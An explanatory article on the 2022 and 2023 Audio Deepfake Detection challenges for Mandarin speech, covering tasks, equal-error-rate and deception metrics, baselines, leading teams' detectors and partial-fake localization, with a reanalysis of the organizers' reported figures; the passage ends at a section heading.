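# The Audio Deepfake Detection (ADD) Challenges of 2022 and 2023

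## What the challenges set out to do and who took part

The Audio Deepfake Detection (ADD) challenges were two open competitions on machine-made Mandarin speech, held in early 2022 and spring 2023. Researchers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Beijing, ran them with partner universities. Most entrants built detectors, programs that judge whether the speech in a recording is genuine. A smaller number synthesized speech to fool those detectors. In 2023, teams could also try to locate the altered part of a recording or identify the software that generated a fake.

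An audio deepfake is speech that a machine has generated or altered to pass for a real recording. Genuine speech, which many papers call "bona fide", is an unaltered recording of a human speaker. The organizers were worried about fraud and deception. *Audio Deepfake Detection* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey by members of the organizing group, cites a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to demand a transfer of $243,000.

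### How fake speech is made

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes the usual text-to-speech system as a chain of components. A front end determines how to read the text aloud, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts the sound, in many systems as a mel spectrogram, which is a picture of how much energy the speech carries at each frequency over time. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

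Voice conversion instead starts with speech and regenerates it in another person's voice while keeping the words. The two techniques have become so similar that some systems now do both.

Given the exact spectrogram of a real recording, most vocoders can rebuild the recording so well that an ordinary listener hears no difference. But a text-to-speech system has to predict the spectrogram, and its prediction deviates from anything a human voice would have produced. King concludes that all synthetic speech contains tell-tale artefacts, audible or not, which a detector has to pick up.

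In partially fake audio, a forger changes only parts of a recording, perhaps swapping a name or replacing a single word with its opposite. The replacement can be synthesized speech or real speech cut from another recording of the same person. If it is real speech, there may be no synthesis artefacts to find.

### How a detector works

For decades the standard detector has had two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier. The extractor reduces the waveform to a manageable set of numbers. A common choice in both ADD challenges was the linear frequency cepstral coefficient, or LFCC. To compute it, a program cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 20 to 30 milliseconds, measures the energy in each frame across a row of evenly spaced frequency bands, takes logarithms, and compresses the result with a cosine transform. One of the 2023 reference systems used 30-millisecond frames starting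 every 15 milliseconds, so a four-second clip yields about 265 sets of coefficients. The even spacing preserves high-frequency detail that the better-known mel-scale features blur, because they imitate the human ear and concentrate their bands in the low frequencies.

The classifier learns from labelled clips. It then gives each new clip a score, and in the ADD challenges a higher score meant the clip was more likely to be genuine. The detector accepts clips that score above a set threshold and rejects the rest. Some newer designs, called end-to-end, skip the hand-made features and learn feature extraction and classification together from the raw waveform.

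Hand-made features reflect what their designers thought would matter, and labelled fakes are expensive to collect. Self-supervised speech models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled recordings, can get around both problems. The best known, wav2vec 2.0, learns by masking short stretches of speech and picking out what belongs in each gap. Researchers then reuse the trained network as a feature extractor and put a classifier on top, so they need labelled fakes only for the last stage. The version in the 2023 challenge had trained on 56,000 hours of audio in 53 languages, far more speech than any collection of deepfakes holds.

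Yi and colleagues report in their survey that a wav2vec 2.0 detector, fine-tuned on labelled data, reached the best published results of 2022 on two standard tests. This is a little surprising, since wav2vec 2.0 is originally trained only on genuine speech. They also cite a finding that a very simple classifier is enough when the speech model is fine-tuned, but that a frozen model needs a deep classifier.

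### The equal error rate

A detector can go wrong by accepting a fake or by rejecting a genuine clip, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Yi, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *ADD 2022*, the organizers' paper on the first challenge, write the two error rates at a threshold θ as

$$P_{fa}(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of fake clips with score} > \theta}{\text{total number of fake clips}}$$

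$$P_{miss}(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of genuine clips with score} < \theta}{\text{total number of genuine clips}}$$

A "false alarm" here is a fake clip accepted as genuine, because the formal task is to detect genuine speech. As θ rises, the system rejects more fakes but also more genuine clips. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the rate of accepted fakes equals the rate of rejected genuine clips, and lower is better.

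Suppose a test has 1,000 fake clips and 200 genuine ones. At one threshold, the detector accepts 100 fakes (10%) and rejects 10 genuine clips (5%). At a higher threshold, it accepts 80 fakes and rejects 16 genuine clips. Both error rates are now 8%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 8%. The larger number of fakes does not affect the EER because each rate is a percentage of its own type of clip.

Random guessing gives an EER of about 50%. A detector with a higher EER tends to score fakes above real speech, so its scores still carry information, and reversing them would turn an EER of *x* into 100% minus *x*. The last-placed entry in the 2022 noise task had an EER of 67.1%. Reversing its scores would have lowered that to 32.9%, close to the average for the task.

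### What ASVspoof had left out

The ADD organizers built on ASVspoof, a series of challenges that began in 2015 and focuses on protecting speaker verification, the technology that checks a caller's claimed identity by voice. King calls the defence "anti-spoofing" when the attack targets a machine and "deepfake detection" when it targets a human listener, though the methods overlap heavily.

The 2015 edition of ASVspoof covered synthesized and converted speech, the 2017 edition covered replayed recordings, and the 2019 edition covered both. The synthetic part of the 2019 test used 19 generators and clean recordings. According to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the top systems had an equal error rate (EER) near zero on this part but did not do as well on other generators. ASVspoof 2021 added a deepfake task.

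The ADD organizers considered that task too narrow. In the 2022 paper, Yi and colleagues objected that it involved only compressed audio, much like the older material. This is slightly harsh, since the 2021 test also included voice conversion systems from two other contests. The gaps they listed are harder to dispute: fakes in real use may have background noise or music, short fake clips may sit inside an otherwise real recording, and new generators appear quickly, so a detector will keep encountering kinds of fake it wasn't trained on.

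The 2022 tasks followed from that list. One task added noise and music to the clips. Another dealt with partial fakes, and *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as the first separate competition track on them. To address new generators, the organizers set up an audio fake game in which some teams generated speech, and the organizers put a portion of it into the test for the teams building detectors. The detection teams therefore could not know which fakes to expect, and the test was not limited to generators the organizers had thought of. Both challenges used Mandarin speech, whereas ASVspoof had used English.

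In *ADD 2023*, the paper on the second challenge, Yi, Tao and colleagues note that ADD 2022 had mostly asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether audio was fake, and that its game had too few rounds. The organizers therefore added a second round of generation and two new tasks, locating the manipulated stretch of a recording and recognizing the algorithm that generated a fake. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ADD 2023*, a longer article on the same challenge, tie the new tasks to forensic work, where an investigator with a doctored recording wants to know which words are false and where the fake came from. The recognition task was open-set, meaning that systems had to sort items into known classes and also spot those that belonged to none of them. Its test included speech from one generator absent from the training data.

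### Organizers, venues and dates

Jiangyan Yi is the first author of both challenge papers, and Jianhua Tao is a corresponding author of both. In the 2022 paper, they and most of their co-authors are affiliated with CASIA's National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition. Haizhou Li, of the National University of Singapore, was the main outside partner. He et al. credit Tao and Li as the organizers of ADD 2022. In the 2023 paper, the CASIA authors are affiliated with its State Key Laboratory of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems. By then Tao had moved to the Department of Automation at Tsinghua University, and Li had added an affiliation with the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

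Of the two challenges, only ADD 2022 was part of the International Conference on Acoustics, Speech and Signal Processing (ICASSP). ICASSP's *Signal Processing Grand Challenges* lists audio deepfake detection among eight contests for 2022. Teams submitted through CodaLab, a competition-hosting website. CodaLab's *ADD 2022* page for the noise task gives an evaluation period of 5 to 13 January 2022 and a limit of 30 submissions per team per day. This limit is generous, since a team that sees its score after every attempt can tune its system to the test.

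A workshop followed at the ACM Multimedia conference in Lisbon on 14 October 2022. Tao, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DDAM '22*, describe it as a meeting place for people working on detection, synthesis, the fake game and adversarial attacks. Junichi Yamagishi, one of the ASVspoof organizers, wrote the opening paper in the proceedings, on the lessons of that series.

ADD 2023 was part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). According to the timetable in IJCAI's 2023 competition listings, registration opened on 13 March, submissions closed on 30 April and teams received the rankings on 5 May. The accompanying workshop, Deepfake Audio Detection and Analysis (DADA 2023), took place in Macao on 19 August. Its proceedings contain the challenge paper and leading teams' descriptions of their systems.

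### Tasks and entries

The table gives the tasks of both years, with the organizers' abbreviations, and the number of teams that entered each one.

| Year | Task | What a team had to do | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Noisy fakes (LF) | Separate genuine from wholly fake speech under noise and music | 42 |
| 2022 | Partial fakes (PF) | Separate genuine recordings from those with short false stretches | 27 |
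| 2022 | Game: detection (FG-D) | Detect fakes over two rounds, with rival teams' speech in round two | 33 |
| 2022 | Game: generation (FG-G) | Produce speech, for set texts and speakers, that detectors accept | 14 |
| 2023 | Game: generation (FG-G) | The same, over two rounds | 14 |
| 2023 | Game: detection (FG-D) | Detect fakes over two rounds, with rival teams' speech in both | 49 |
| 2023 | Location (RL) | Mark the manipulated stretches in a recording | 16 |
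| 2023 | Algorithm recognition (AR) | Name the generator, or flag it as unknown | 11 |

These figures are much smaller than the ones usually given for the challenges, which count the teams that requested the data. More than 120 teams from 15 countries requested the 2022 data, and 145 teams requested the 2023 data. The organizers reported that those 145 teams came from 12 countries in their 2023 paper and from 15 in their 2024 article, without explaining the difference. Teams could request the data without entering, and the 2023 task with the most entries had 49. Adding up the rows would not give the number of teams, because a team could enter several tasks.

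The organizers' survey lists higher counts of 48, 33 and 39 for the three detection tasks of 2022. Each is six more than the number in the table, so the survey's counts almost certainly include the six reference systems that the organizers ran.

Some entries in the game were also incomplete. In 2022, the organizers recorded a missing round as an EER of 100%, so apparently only 19 of the 33 detection teams took part in both rounds. The 2023 rankings list the same value for 23 of the 49 teams, which leaves 26 with results for both rounds.

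### The baselines

The reference systems, or baselines, gave teams something to measure themselves against. In 2022 there were three kinds:

- The Gaussian mixture model (GMM), the oldest design, describes the LFCC values of genuine and fake speech as two sets of overlapping bell curves and scores a clip by which set fits it better.
- The light convolutional neural network (LCNN) takes the same LFCCs but reads them much as an image classifier reads a picture, with small filters that it learns from the training clips.
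- RawNet2 is an end-to-end network that works on the raw waveform and learns its own filters.

The organizers trained each baseline twice, once on the common training set and once with a small extra "adaptation" set that resembled the test for that task. They didn't use data augmentation, the common practice of adding noise or echo to training clips to make a detector more robust, so the baselines were fairly weak.

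For the detection side of the 2023 game, the organizers kept the GMM and LCNN baselines and replaced RawNet2 with an LCNN that used wav2vec 2.0 features. RawNet2 became a published target for the generation teams to attack in their second round. The location task also had an LCNN baseline, adapted to classify each segment, while algorithm recognition used a ResNet, a deeper image-style network. Because the game had one LCNN using LFCCs and another using wav2vec 2.0 features, teams could see roughly how much a self-supervised model added before they built their own systems.

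## Detecting fully synthetic speech in noise and against rival teams

### The 2022 noise task

The organizers called the first task of 2022 "low-quality fake audio detection". The name is slightly misleading, because the synthesized speech itself could be very good. The low quality came from noise or background music in both the fake and the genuine clips.

Teams trained mostly on clean speech. The common training set contained 24,072 fake clips and 3,012 genuine ones taken from AISHELL-3, a public corpus of Mandarin recordings. For this task, the organizers added an adaptation set of 300 genuine and 700 fake clips with noise. The test set had 109,199 clips.

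In the 2022 paper, Yi and colleagues report a best equal error rate (EER) of 21.7%, meaning the winning detector misjudged more than one clip in five. The average EER, including the baselines, was 31.7%. Only 3 of the 42 teams beat the best baseline, a simple Gaussian mixture model (GMM) with an EER of 24.1%. The GMM did almost as well without the adaptation clips (25.2%). The neural baselines ranged from 29.9% to 35.2%.

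The winning team came from Vicomtech, a research centre in San Sebastián, Spain. *The Vicomtech Audio Deepfake Detection System Based on Wav2vec2* (Martín-Doñas and Álvarez, 2022) describes a small classifier on top of the speech model wav2vec 2.0. The model passes the sound through 24 layers, each of which reworks the output of the one before. The last layer suits speech recognition, but earlier work on recognizing speakers and emotions had found more useful information in the first or middle layers. The team therefore fed the output of every layer to the classifier, which learned how much weight to give each one. They froze the speech model and trained only the classifier.

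The classifier condenses each clip into a single vector, using the mean and spread of the features over time. The clip's score is the cosine of the angle between this vector and a learned direction that represents genuine speech, so a vector pointing in nearly that direction scores close to 1.

Martín-Doñas and Álvarez also varied the training data. With the common training set alone, the system had an EER of 32.20%. Adding the thousand or so adaptation clips cut this to 22.62%. The team then passed training clips through filters that remove the higher frequencies, much as a telephone line does, and the EER fell to 21.71%. Using a speech model trained on 53 languages instead of 128 raised the EER by about one percentage point.

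Without the adaptation clips, the system was seven points behind a GMM trained on the same data. Wav2vec 2.0 helped only once the classifier had trained on some noisy examples, so these figures don't really support crediting it with the win.

The third-placed team did not use wav2vec 2.0. In *CAU_KU team's submission to ADD 2022 Challenge task 1*, Kwak, Yang and colleagues (2022) report an EER of 23.8% from five networks that take spectrograms as input. They masked parts of the frequency range during training. This resembles Vicomtech's filtering, and both methods presumably make a detector less likely to rely on a frequency band that noise may cover in the test.

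### How the fake game worked

The 2022 game ran as follows:

1. The organizers gave the generation teams texts and ten speaker identities from AISHELL-3. The teams submitted synthesized speech in those voices. The organizers checked that it was intelligible and resembled the right speaker, so that nobody could win by submitting interference.
2. On 23 December 2021, the detection teams began scoring a first test set of 112,861 clips. The fakes in it came from the organizers.
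3. Round two opened on 3 January 2022. The organizers kept the whole first test set and added 4,000 clips, drawn from the generation teams' speech.
4. The competition closed on 11 January, and the organizers ranked the two sides separately.

The measure for generators was the deception success rate (DSR):

$$DSR = \frac{W}{A \times N}$$

Here *A* is the number of clips a team submitted for evaluation, *N* is the number of detectors, and *W* is the total number of wrong verdicts the detectors gave on those clips. If 20 detectors each judge 1,000 clips and 11,000 of the 20,000 verdicts are wrong, the DSR is 55%.

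Each detector uses the threshold that produces its own EER. Finding that threshold requires the correct labels, so a detector in real use could do better or worse against the same fakes. The DSR also depends on the other entrants, since a mediocre generator will score well against weak detectors.

For detectors, the organizers combined the EERs of the two rounds into a weighted EER:

$$WEER = 0.4 \times EER_{R1} + 0.6 \times EER_{R2}$$

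The 2022 winner had an EER of 8.6% in round one and 11.1% in round two. Its weighted EER was 0.4 × 8.6 + 0.6 × 11.1 = 10.1%. Another team did better in round one (8.3%) and a third did better in round two (11.0%), but neither did as well over both rounds combined.

Fakes from rivals were only about 3.4% of the clips in round two, although the weights suggest they made up most of the score. All the other clips counted in both rounds. A detector could therefore miss a large share of the rival clips and still have a respectable EER. This explains how a dozen detection teams finished round two with EERs of about 15% or less, even though the 14 generation teams had an average DSR of 56.1% and the best reached 93.8%.

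### Did rivals' fakes defeat the detectors in 2022?

Yi and colleagues concluded that detection got clearly worse once the test included rival teams' clips. The average EER they reported more than doubled, from 20.7% in round one to 43.1% in round two.

Most of that increase comes from counting missing entries as 100%, because round two had twelve missing entries and round one had two. The table shows averages recalculated from the published results, including the six baselines.

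| Systems included | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| All 39, with missing results as 100% | 20.7% | 43.1% |
| Those with a result in that round (37 and 27) | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| The 25 with results in both rounds | 14.0% | 16.9% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it covers the same systems in each round. Their average EER rose by about 3 points, compared with 22 in the organizers' version. The organizers' average weighted EER of 34.2% has the same problem.

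The rise was real, though. The baselines show it best, because the organizers presumably ran the same models in both rounds while teams could improve theirs. Their average error rate went from 15.6% to 19.7%. Since the rival clips were a small addition, they must have been considerably harder than the rest. The 2022 paper doesn't give the number of fakes in the first test set, so we can't calculate an error rate for the rival clips alone. Four of the 25 systems, including one baseline, improved in round two.

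### How the leading 2022 teams adapted

The winning team came from Beike, a company in Beijing. *Audio Deepfake Detection System with Neural Stitching for ADD 2022* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, a 34-layer network of a kind used for images. It takes linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) as input. The team added noise, music, echo and compression to the training clips to prepare the network for unfamiliar audio.

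After training, they also removed one of the network's late layers and connected the layer before it directly to the output, a step they call neural stitching. They reasoned that later layers specialize in the training data while earlier ones learn more general features. On the round-one test, stitching reduced the EER from 21.14% to 12.96%.

Adjusting the settings reduced the error further, though some changes raised it sharply. The EER was 10.42% with 800-millisecond stretches of speech as input, 8.83% with 600, 17.31% with 500 and 44.31% with 1,500. Yan and colleagues made these comparisons on the round-one test set itself, and Yi and colleagues allowed 30 submissions a day, as in the noise task. The final 8.6% therefore probably underestimates the detector's error rate on new audio. The round-two figure has some of the same problem, because that test contained all the round-one clips.

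Teams had some excuse for tuning on the test data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), who placed fourth, reported in *Deepfake Detection System for the ADD Challenge Track 3.2* that the game's own adaptation set was almost useless because their models already classified nearly all of it correctly. They used the adaptation set from the noise task instead.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs of splicing in the second test set. For round two, they added a detector of partially fake audio that they had built for another task, and their EER fell from 13.11% to 11.96%. The same addition raised their round-one EER from 9.59% to 10.93%, so the detector helped with the rivals' clips but made the system less accurate on the rest.

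The most useful part of their paper explains why combining detectors helped so little. Averaging the scores of several models usually helps because one model's score can offset another's error. It reduced the error of the team's models by about 21% in relative terms on the ASVspoof 2019 test, but by only about 7% in the ADD game. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores, they found that most were close to the extremes. Two models often classified the same clip in opposite ways, both with high confidence. The team attributed this to the models overfitting the clean training set, which made their confidence unreliable on unfamiliar audio.

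### The wider test of 2023

For the second game, the organizers deliberately kept the training data narrow and made the test much broader. The breakdown below is from Yi and colleagues' 2024 article.

| | Training set | Round-one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 3,012 clips from one corpus | 80,012 clips from six corpora and a set of phone recordings |
| Fake speech | 24,072 clips from six vocoders | 33,376 clips from those vocoders, four other synthesis or editing systems, ten commercial services, a 2020 synthesis contest and rival teams |

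The six vocoders from the training set produced only 17% of the fakes in the test. Rival teams supplied 36%, and this time their speech was in both rounds. The other sources included an end-to-end text-to-speech model and a speech editor. Some of the new material was less new than the rest, because at least one of the added systems used a vocoder from the training set.

The genuine speech changed just as much. It included meetings, commands to a smart speaker and recordings from across a room, and round two added emotional speech. A detector trained on only one clean corpus could easily misclassify genuine speech as synthetic because of an unfamiliar room or microphone.

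The baselines did badly. The GMM had a weighted EER of 53.04%, slightly worse than guessing. The light convolutional neural network (LCNN) had 66.72% with LFCCs but 30.35% with wav2vec 2.0 features. The text and results table of the organizers' 2023 paper are inconsistent about which baseline was best, but their 2024 article confirms that it was the wav2vec 2.0 version. The GMM had been the best baseline in the 2022 noise task, so using a simple model did not guarantee robustness.

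The top five teams scored as follows.

| Place | Round one | Round two | Weighted EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.56% | 13.05% | 12.45% |
| 2 | 21.11% | 15.82% | 17.93% |
| 3 | 23.44% | 21.26% | 22.13% |
| 4 | 23.51% | 21.75% | 22.45% |
| 5 | 24.06% | 22.59% | 23.17% |

Four of the five teams improved in round two. The improvement could reflect easier rival fakes, any changes the teams made to their systems between rounds, or the organizers' changes to some of the genuine speech.

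### Why the 2023 winner was so far ahead

The winning team was from the University of Science and Technology of China, with colleagues at China Merchants Bank. *The USTC-NERCSLIP System for the Track 1.2 of Audio Deepfake Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes their single system, wav2vec 2.0 followed by a classifier called AASIST. AASIST represents parts of the sound as points in a network and learns which connections between them, across time and frequency, reveal a fake. Both components were publicly available and also used by other teams.

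The winners' training data set them apart. They used three traditional vocoders and one neural vocoder to rebuild each genuine training clip from its acoustic description. The rebuilt clips kept the original words and voice but carried traces of the vocoder. This gave the team 21,276 new fakes without any outside recordings.

The team tested the effect on the first round. With added noise but no vocoder-made fakes, the system had an EER of 40.53%. Fakes from the traditional vocoders cut this to 25.45%, and the neural vocoder cut it to 11.56%. Noise mattered less, since the EER was 19.15% when the team kept all the vocoder fakes but left out the two kinds of noise they were comparing.

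Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of synthesis methods in training. This can only be part of the explanation, because two of their four vocoders were already among the six in the organizers' training set. Matching each fake to a genuine clip may also have helped, since when both share the same words, speaker and room, a classifier has little to learn from except the vocoder's traces.

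The runner-up had independent evidence for the same method. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detection through Confidence Calibration*, made the same number of fakes with four traditional vocoders. In round one, the EER of their LCNN fell from 38.45% to 27.31%, and that of another network from 51.88% to 23.29%. These systems read spectrograms, so the benefit didn't depend on wav2vec 2.0. (The organizers' 2024 article lists this team as a wav2vec 2.0 user, but the team's own paper describes only spectrogram and raw-audio models.)

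Several members of this team had also written the 2022 paper on overconfidence, and for round two they tried to correct the problem. They gave one model an extra output for uncertainty and trained it to raise that output on audio unlike the training data. Its EER was 19.34%, lower than that of one of their ordinary networks but higher than their LCNN's 17.69%. Combining four models reduced the team's EER to 15.82%.

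### A near-perfect detector that failed

The third-placed team, from Chung-Ang University and Korea University, also tried wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, training and testing it separately on two datasets (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *CAU KU deep fake detection system for ADD 2023 challenge*). Its EER was 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019. On the 2023 game data, its EER was 0.12% on the development set (labelled clips that teams use to check their progress) but 39.83% on the round-one test.

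This is very close to the 40.53% that Wu and colleagues measured before they added their vocoder fakes. Two laboratories with similar designs got similarly poor results, and one of them then reduced its figure to 11.56%, largely by changing the training data. The two systems differed in their details, but the results strongly suggest that the choice of fakes mattered more than the choice of model.

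The development set resembled the training set so closely that nearly every neural model scored well on it, so development scores did not reveal these problems. Han and colleagues found that further training could lower the development EER while raising the test EER. They went back to a GMM, this time with wav2vec 2.0 features, hoping that a simpler classifier would overfit less. Its EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 9.8%, among the worst of the team's models, but its 26.28% in the second round of the ADD game was the best of their single models.

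Their results with augmentation also differed from the winners'. They tried blending pairs of training clips and masking frequency bands, neither of which adds new examples of what a vocoder does to speech. Blending raised the round-one EER of their best single model from 29.75% to 37.12%. Masking made little difference, though it had worked well for the same group in the 2022 noise task.

### The generators in 2023

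In each round, every generation team synthesized 499 sentences in two voices, making 998 clips. In round two, the clips also had to evade detection by the published RawNet2 baseline, and each team's final score combined its success against this model and against the detection teams.

The best overall score was 44.97%, followed by 43.63% and 41.48%. The 2022 winner had reached 93.8%, but the two years' scores aren't comparable because both the detectors and the scoring had changed. Yi and colleagues describe the systems of five leading teams in the 2024 article. All five used text-to-speech, although the rules also allowed voice conversion. Four generated speech in the voices of known speakers by giving each speaker a simple label, which was enough because all the target speakers were in the training corpus.

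Scoring a generator against a single detector can be misleading. In the organizers' 2023 rankings, the second-placed team fooled the published baseline 77% of the time but rival teams' detectors only 28% of the time. A score based on the baseline alone would have made the team look nearly three times as deceptive as it was against its rivals' detectors.

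## Finding the faked part and naming the generator

### Why partial fakes are hard to detect

A partial fake can change the meaning of a recording by replacing a single word and leaving the rest genuine. In "Li Na approved the loan", changing the name shifts responsibility to someone else, and replacing "approved" with "rejected" reverses the decision.

Detectors that give each clip a single score can miss a short faked segment because they usually average over time. If half a second of a ten-second recording is fake, genuine speech makes up 95% of the average. The faked share is even smaller in the dataset that accompanies *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026), where one replaced word takes up about 2.8% of a clip on average.

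The CASIA group had measured the problem before the first challenge. *Half-Truth* (Yi, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of Mandarin sentences from AISHELL-3 with one edit each. The group either swapped a person, place, organization or time for another, or replaced a word with its opposite from a list of 181 pairs. They then synthesized the whole edited sentence in the speaker's voice, because their system made a full sentence sound more natural than a single word. They cut out the new word, matched its volume and put it in place of the original.

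The table shows the equal error rates (EERs) on fully and partially fake clips for a GMM and an LCNN, two designs that later served as ADD baselines.

| Fakes used in training | GMM, full | GMM, partial | LCNN, full | LCNN, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full only | 0.022% | 33.38% | 0.11% | 38.12% |
| Partial only | 0.14% | 12.67% | 0.65% | 4.50% |
| Both | 0.04% | 13.92% | 0.54% | 2.90% |

The detectors in the first row caught synthetic speech almost perfectly when it filled the clip, but failed when speech from the same generator filled only part of it. Training on partial fakes largely solved this problem for the LCNN, but its lowest error rate on them rose from 2.90% to 6.99% when a different version of the generator was used.

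### The 2022 task

ADD 2022 asked only whether a clip contained a false stretch, not where it was. The test set had 100,625 clips.

The organizers gave teams very little suitable training material. Every fake in the common training set was fake from beginning to end, and the adaptation set for this task had 1,052 partial fakes but no genuine clips. All three baseline designs did slightly worse when the organizers added this set to the training data. The GMM's EER, for instance, rose from 45.8% to 47.5%. This is probably because most of the sound in a partial fake is genuine, so a simple classifier that treats the whole clip as fake becomes more likely to label genuine speech as fake.

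The best baseline, the GMM, had an EER of 45.8%, not much better than guessing. According to Yi and colleagues, 21 of the 27 teams beat it, the best EER was 4.8%, and the average, including the baselines, was 37.9%. Three teams had EERs below 10%, but the fourth had 16.6% and the median team had 38.6%.

The winners were Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2022), with *Fake Audio Detection Based On Unsupervised Pretraining Models*. Cai, Wang and Li (2023), in *Waveform Boundary Detection for Partially Spoofed Audio*, credit them with the best result and describe their system as a fine-tuned wav2vec model with one billion parameters. It was about ten times the size of the wav2vec model that Cai and his co-authors used, and too large to fit on their own machine. The winning system scored each clip as a whole, so it could not show which words were fake. Its success shows that a large enough model, suitably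 trained, can detect a short fake from a whole-clip score.

The second-placed team, from Taiwan and Hong Kong, made its detector look for the false stretch. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Fake Audio Detection by Self-Attention-Based Fake Span Discovery*, report an EER of 7.9%. They borrowed the idea from software that answers a question by marking a passage in a document. For every frame of the recording, their network produces one score for "the fake starts here" and another for "the fake ends here". If the true start and end are frames *s* and *e*, the training penalty is

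$$L_{span} = -\left(\log \frac{\exp(a^{start}_s)}{\sum_t \exp(a^{start}_t)} + \log \frac{\exp(a^{end}_e)}{\sum_t \exp(a^{end}_t)}\right)$$

Each fraction is the share of the total that the network assigns to the correct frame. The penalty is zero if both shares are 1 and grows as the network assigns more of the total to other frames. The team added this penalty to the usual one for misclassifying a clip as genuine or fake, but left it out for genuine clips because they have no faked stretch.

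The organizers' training set had no partial fakes, so Wu and colleagues made their own by inserting pieces of the supplied fakes, pieces of other real recordings, and real speech rebuilt with two traditional vocoders. Detectors without the start-and-end task had EERs of around 40%. The best single detector with it reached 11.1%, and averaging five of them gave the final 7.9%. The gain was almost certainly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the team rejected the 40% detectors after poor results on the adaptation set and doesn't seem to have run them on the official test set.

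Cai and colleagues later tried a third approach on the 2022 data, looking for the joins. Their network labels each 20-millisecond frame as near a join or not, and the clip's score is the mean of the four most suspicious frames, so genuine speech elsewhere can't dilute it, however long the recording is. The EER was 6.58% with wav2vec features, better than any single detector from the second-placed team, and 12.71% with ordinary spectral features.

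### The 2023 location task

In 2023, teams had to judge whether each clip was genuine and mark any false stretches. The training fakes came from the Half-Truth dataset, in which every replacement is synthetic. The test set was much broader, with 20,000 genuine and 30,000 manipulated clips. In their 2024 article, Yi and colleagues divide the manipulated clips into three equal groups: those with one spliced stretch, those with two, and those altered by a speech-editing model that generates new speech to fit its surroundings. The spliced material was either synthesized or taken from another recording of the same speaker. The organizers also added noise, changed file formats and, according to He and colleagues, smoothed the joins.

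The organizers scored location by duration, with fake audio as the thing to find. Precision is the share of the marked audio that is really fake, and recall is the share of the fake audio that the system marked:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

TP is fake audio marked as fake, FP is genuine audio marked as fake, and FN is fake audio marked as genuine. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

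Suppose the false word in a five-second clip runs from 2.0 to 2.6 seconds, and a system marks 2.2 to 3.0 seconds. The overlap is 0.4 seconds, so precision is 0.4/0.8, or 50%, recall is 0.4/0.6, or 67%, and F1 is 57%. The system labels 88% of the clip correctly, but so would a system that marked nothing, and its F1 would be zero.

The final score combined F1 with sentence accuracy, the share of clips that a system correctly called genuine or manipulated:

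$$Score = 0.3 \times A_{sentence} + 0.7 \times F_1$$

The winner had a sentence accuracy of 82.23% and an F1 of 60.66%, so its score was 0.3 × 82.23 + 0.7 × 60.66 = 67.13%. Calling every clip manipulated would have given a sentence accuracy of 60%. The next two teams scored 62.49% and 62.02%, the average for the 16 teams was 48.82%, and the LCNN baseline scored 42.25%. Twelve teams are above the baseline in the ranking that Yi and colleagues published in 2023, although they wrote in the text that eleven were.

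### How the winning system located fakes

The winners included the researchers who had worked on detecting joins. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The DKU-DUKEECE System for the Manipulation Region Location Task of ADD 2023*, confirm the first place and describe three components:

- The boundary detector finds joins, as in the earlier work, but can't tell which side of a join is fake.
- The frame-level fake detector has almost the same design, and judges whether each 20-millisecond frame is genuine or synthetic.
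- A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, trains only on genuine speech. Speech that it considers improbable is suspect, whatever generator produced it.

The boundary detector was the strongest part. Used alone, it gave a sentence accuracy of 77.47% when the team labelled every clip with a detected join as manipulated and every other clip as genuine. The fake detector did badly by itself, with an F1 of at most 34.46% on the official test, because it handled unfamiliar synthesis poorly. One version had an EER of 0.07% on the development set but 10.45% on a harder set that the team made by rebuilding speech with another vocoder.

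To combine the two, the team cut each clip at the detected joins and applied a set of rules:

1. If there were no joins, the clip was fake when at least 40% of its frames looked fake.
2. If one join divided the clip in two, the piece with the larger share of fake-looking frames was fake, provided that share exceeded 40%. Otherwise, the shorter piece was fake.
3. If two joins divided it in three, the middle piece was fake.
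4. If there were more pieces, the fake detector judged each one separately.

The rule for three pieces ignores the fake detector, so it also works when the replacement is real speech with no synthesis artefacts. Cai and colleagues took the rule from the training set, where a replaced word normally has genuine speech on both sides. It would mislabel every piece of a recording in which someone had replaced the first and last words and left the middle alone. Some of the winning score therefore reflects knowledge of how the organizers made their fakes.

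These rules gave a score of 65.38%. The autoencoder then reassessed clips with either no detected joins or more than ten, which raised the score to 67.13%. The team called a clip fake if it was among the 45% that deviated most from genuine speech. That cutoff suits a large test set with many fakes, but would need resetting for a collection where fakes are rare.

The third-placed team, Li, Zeng and colleagues, did not use a self-supervised speech model. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network and Multitask Learning for Manipulation Region Location* describes their fairly small network, which takes a spectrogram as input and makes a decision for every 10 milliseconds of audio. They found the official development set too easy and built a harder one from the fake game's data. As in the fake game, changing the training data made a very large difference. Adding noise and echo to the clips raised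 their F1 from 33.6% to 54.49%.

### Comparing the two years

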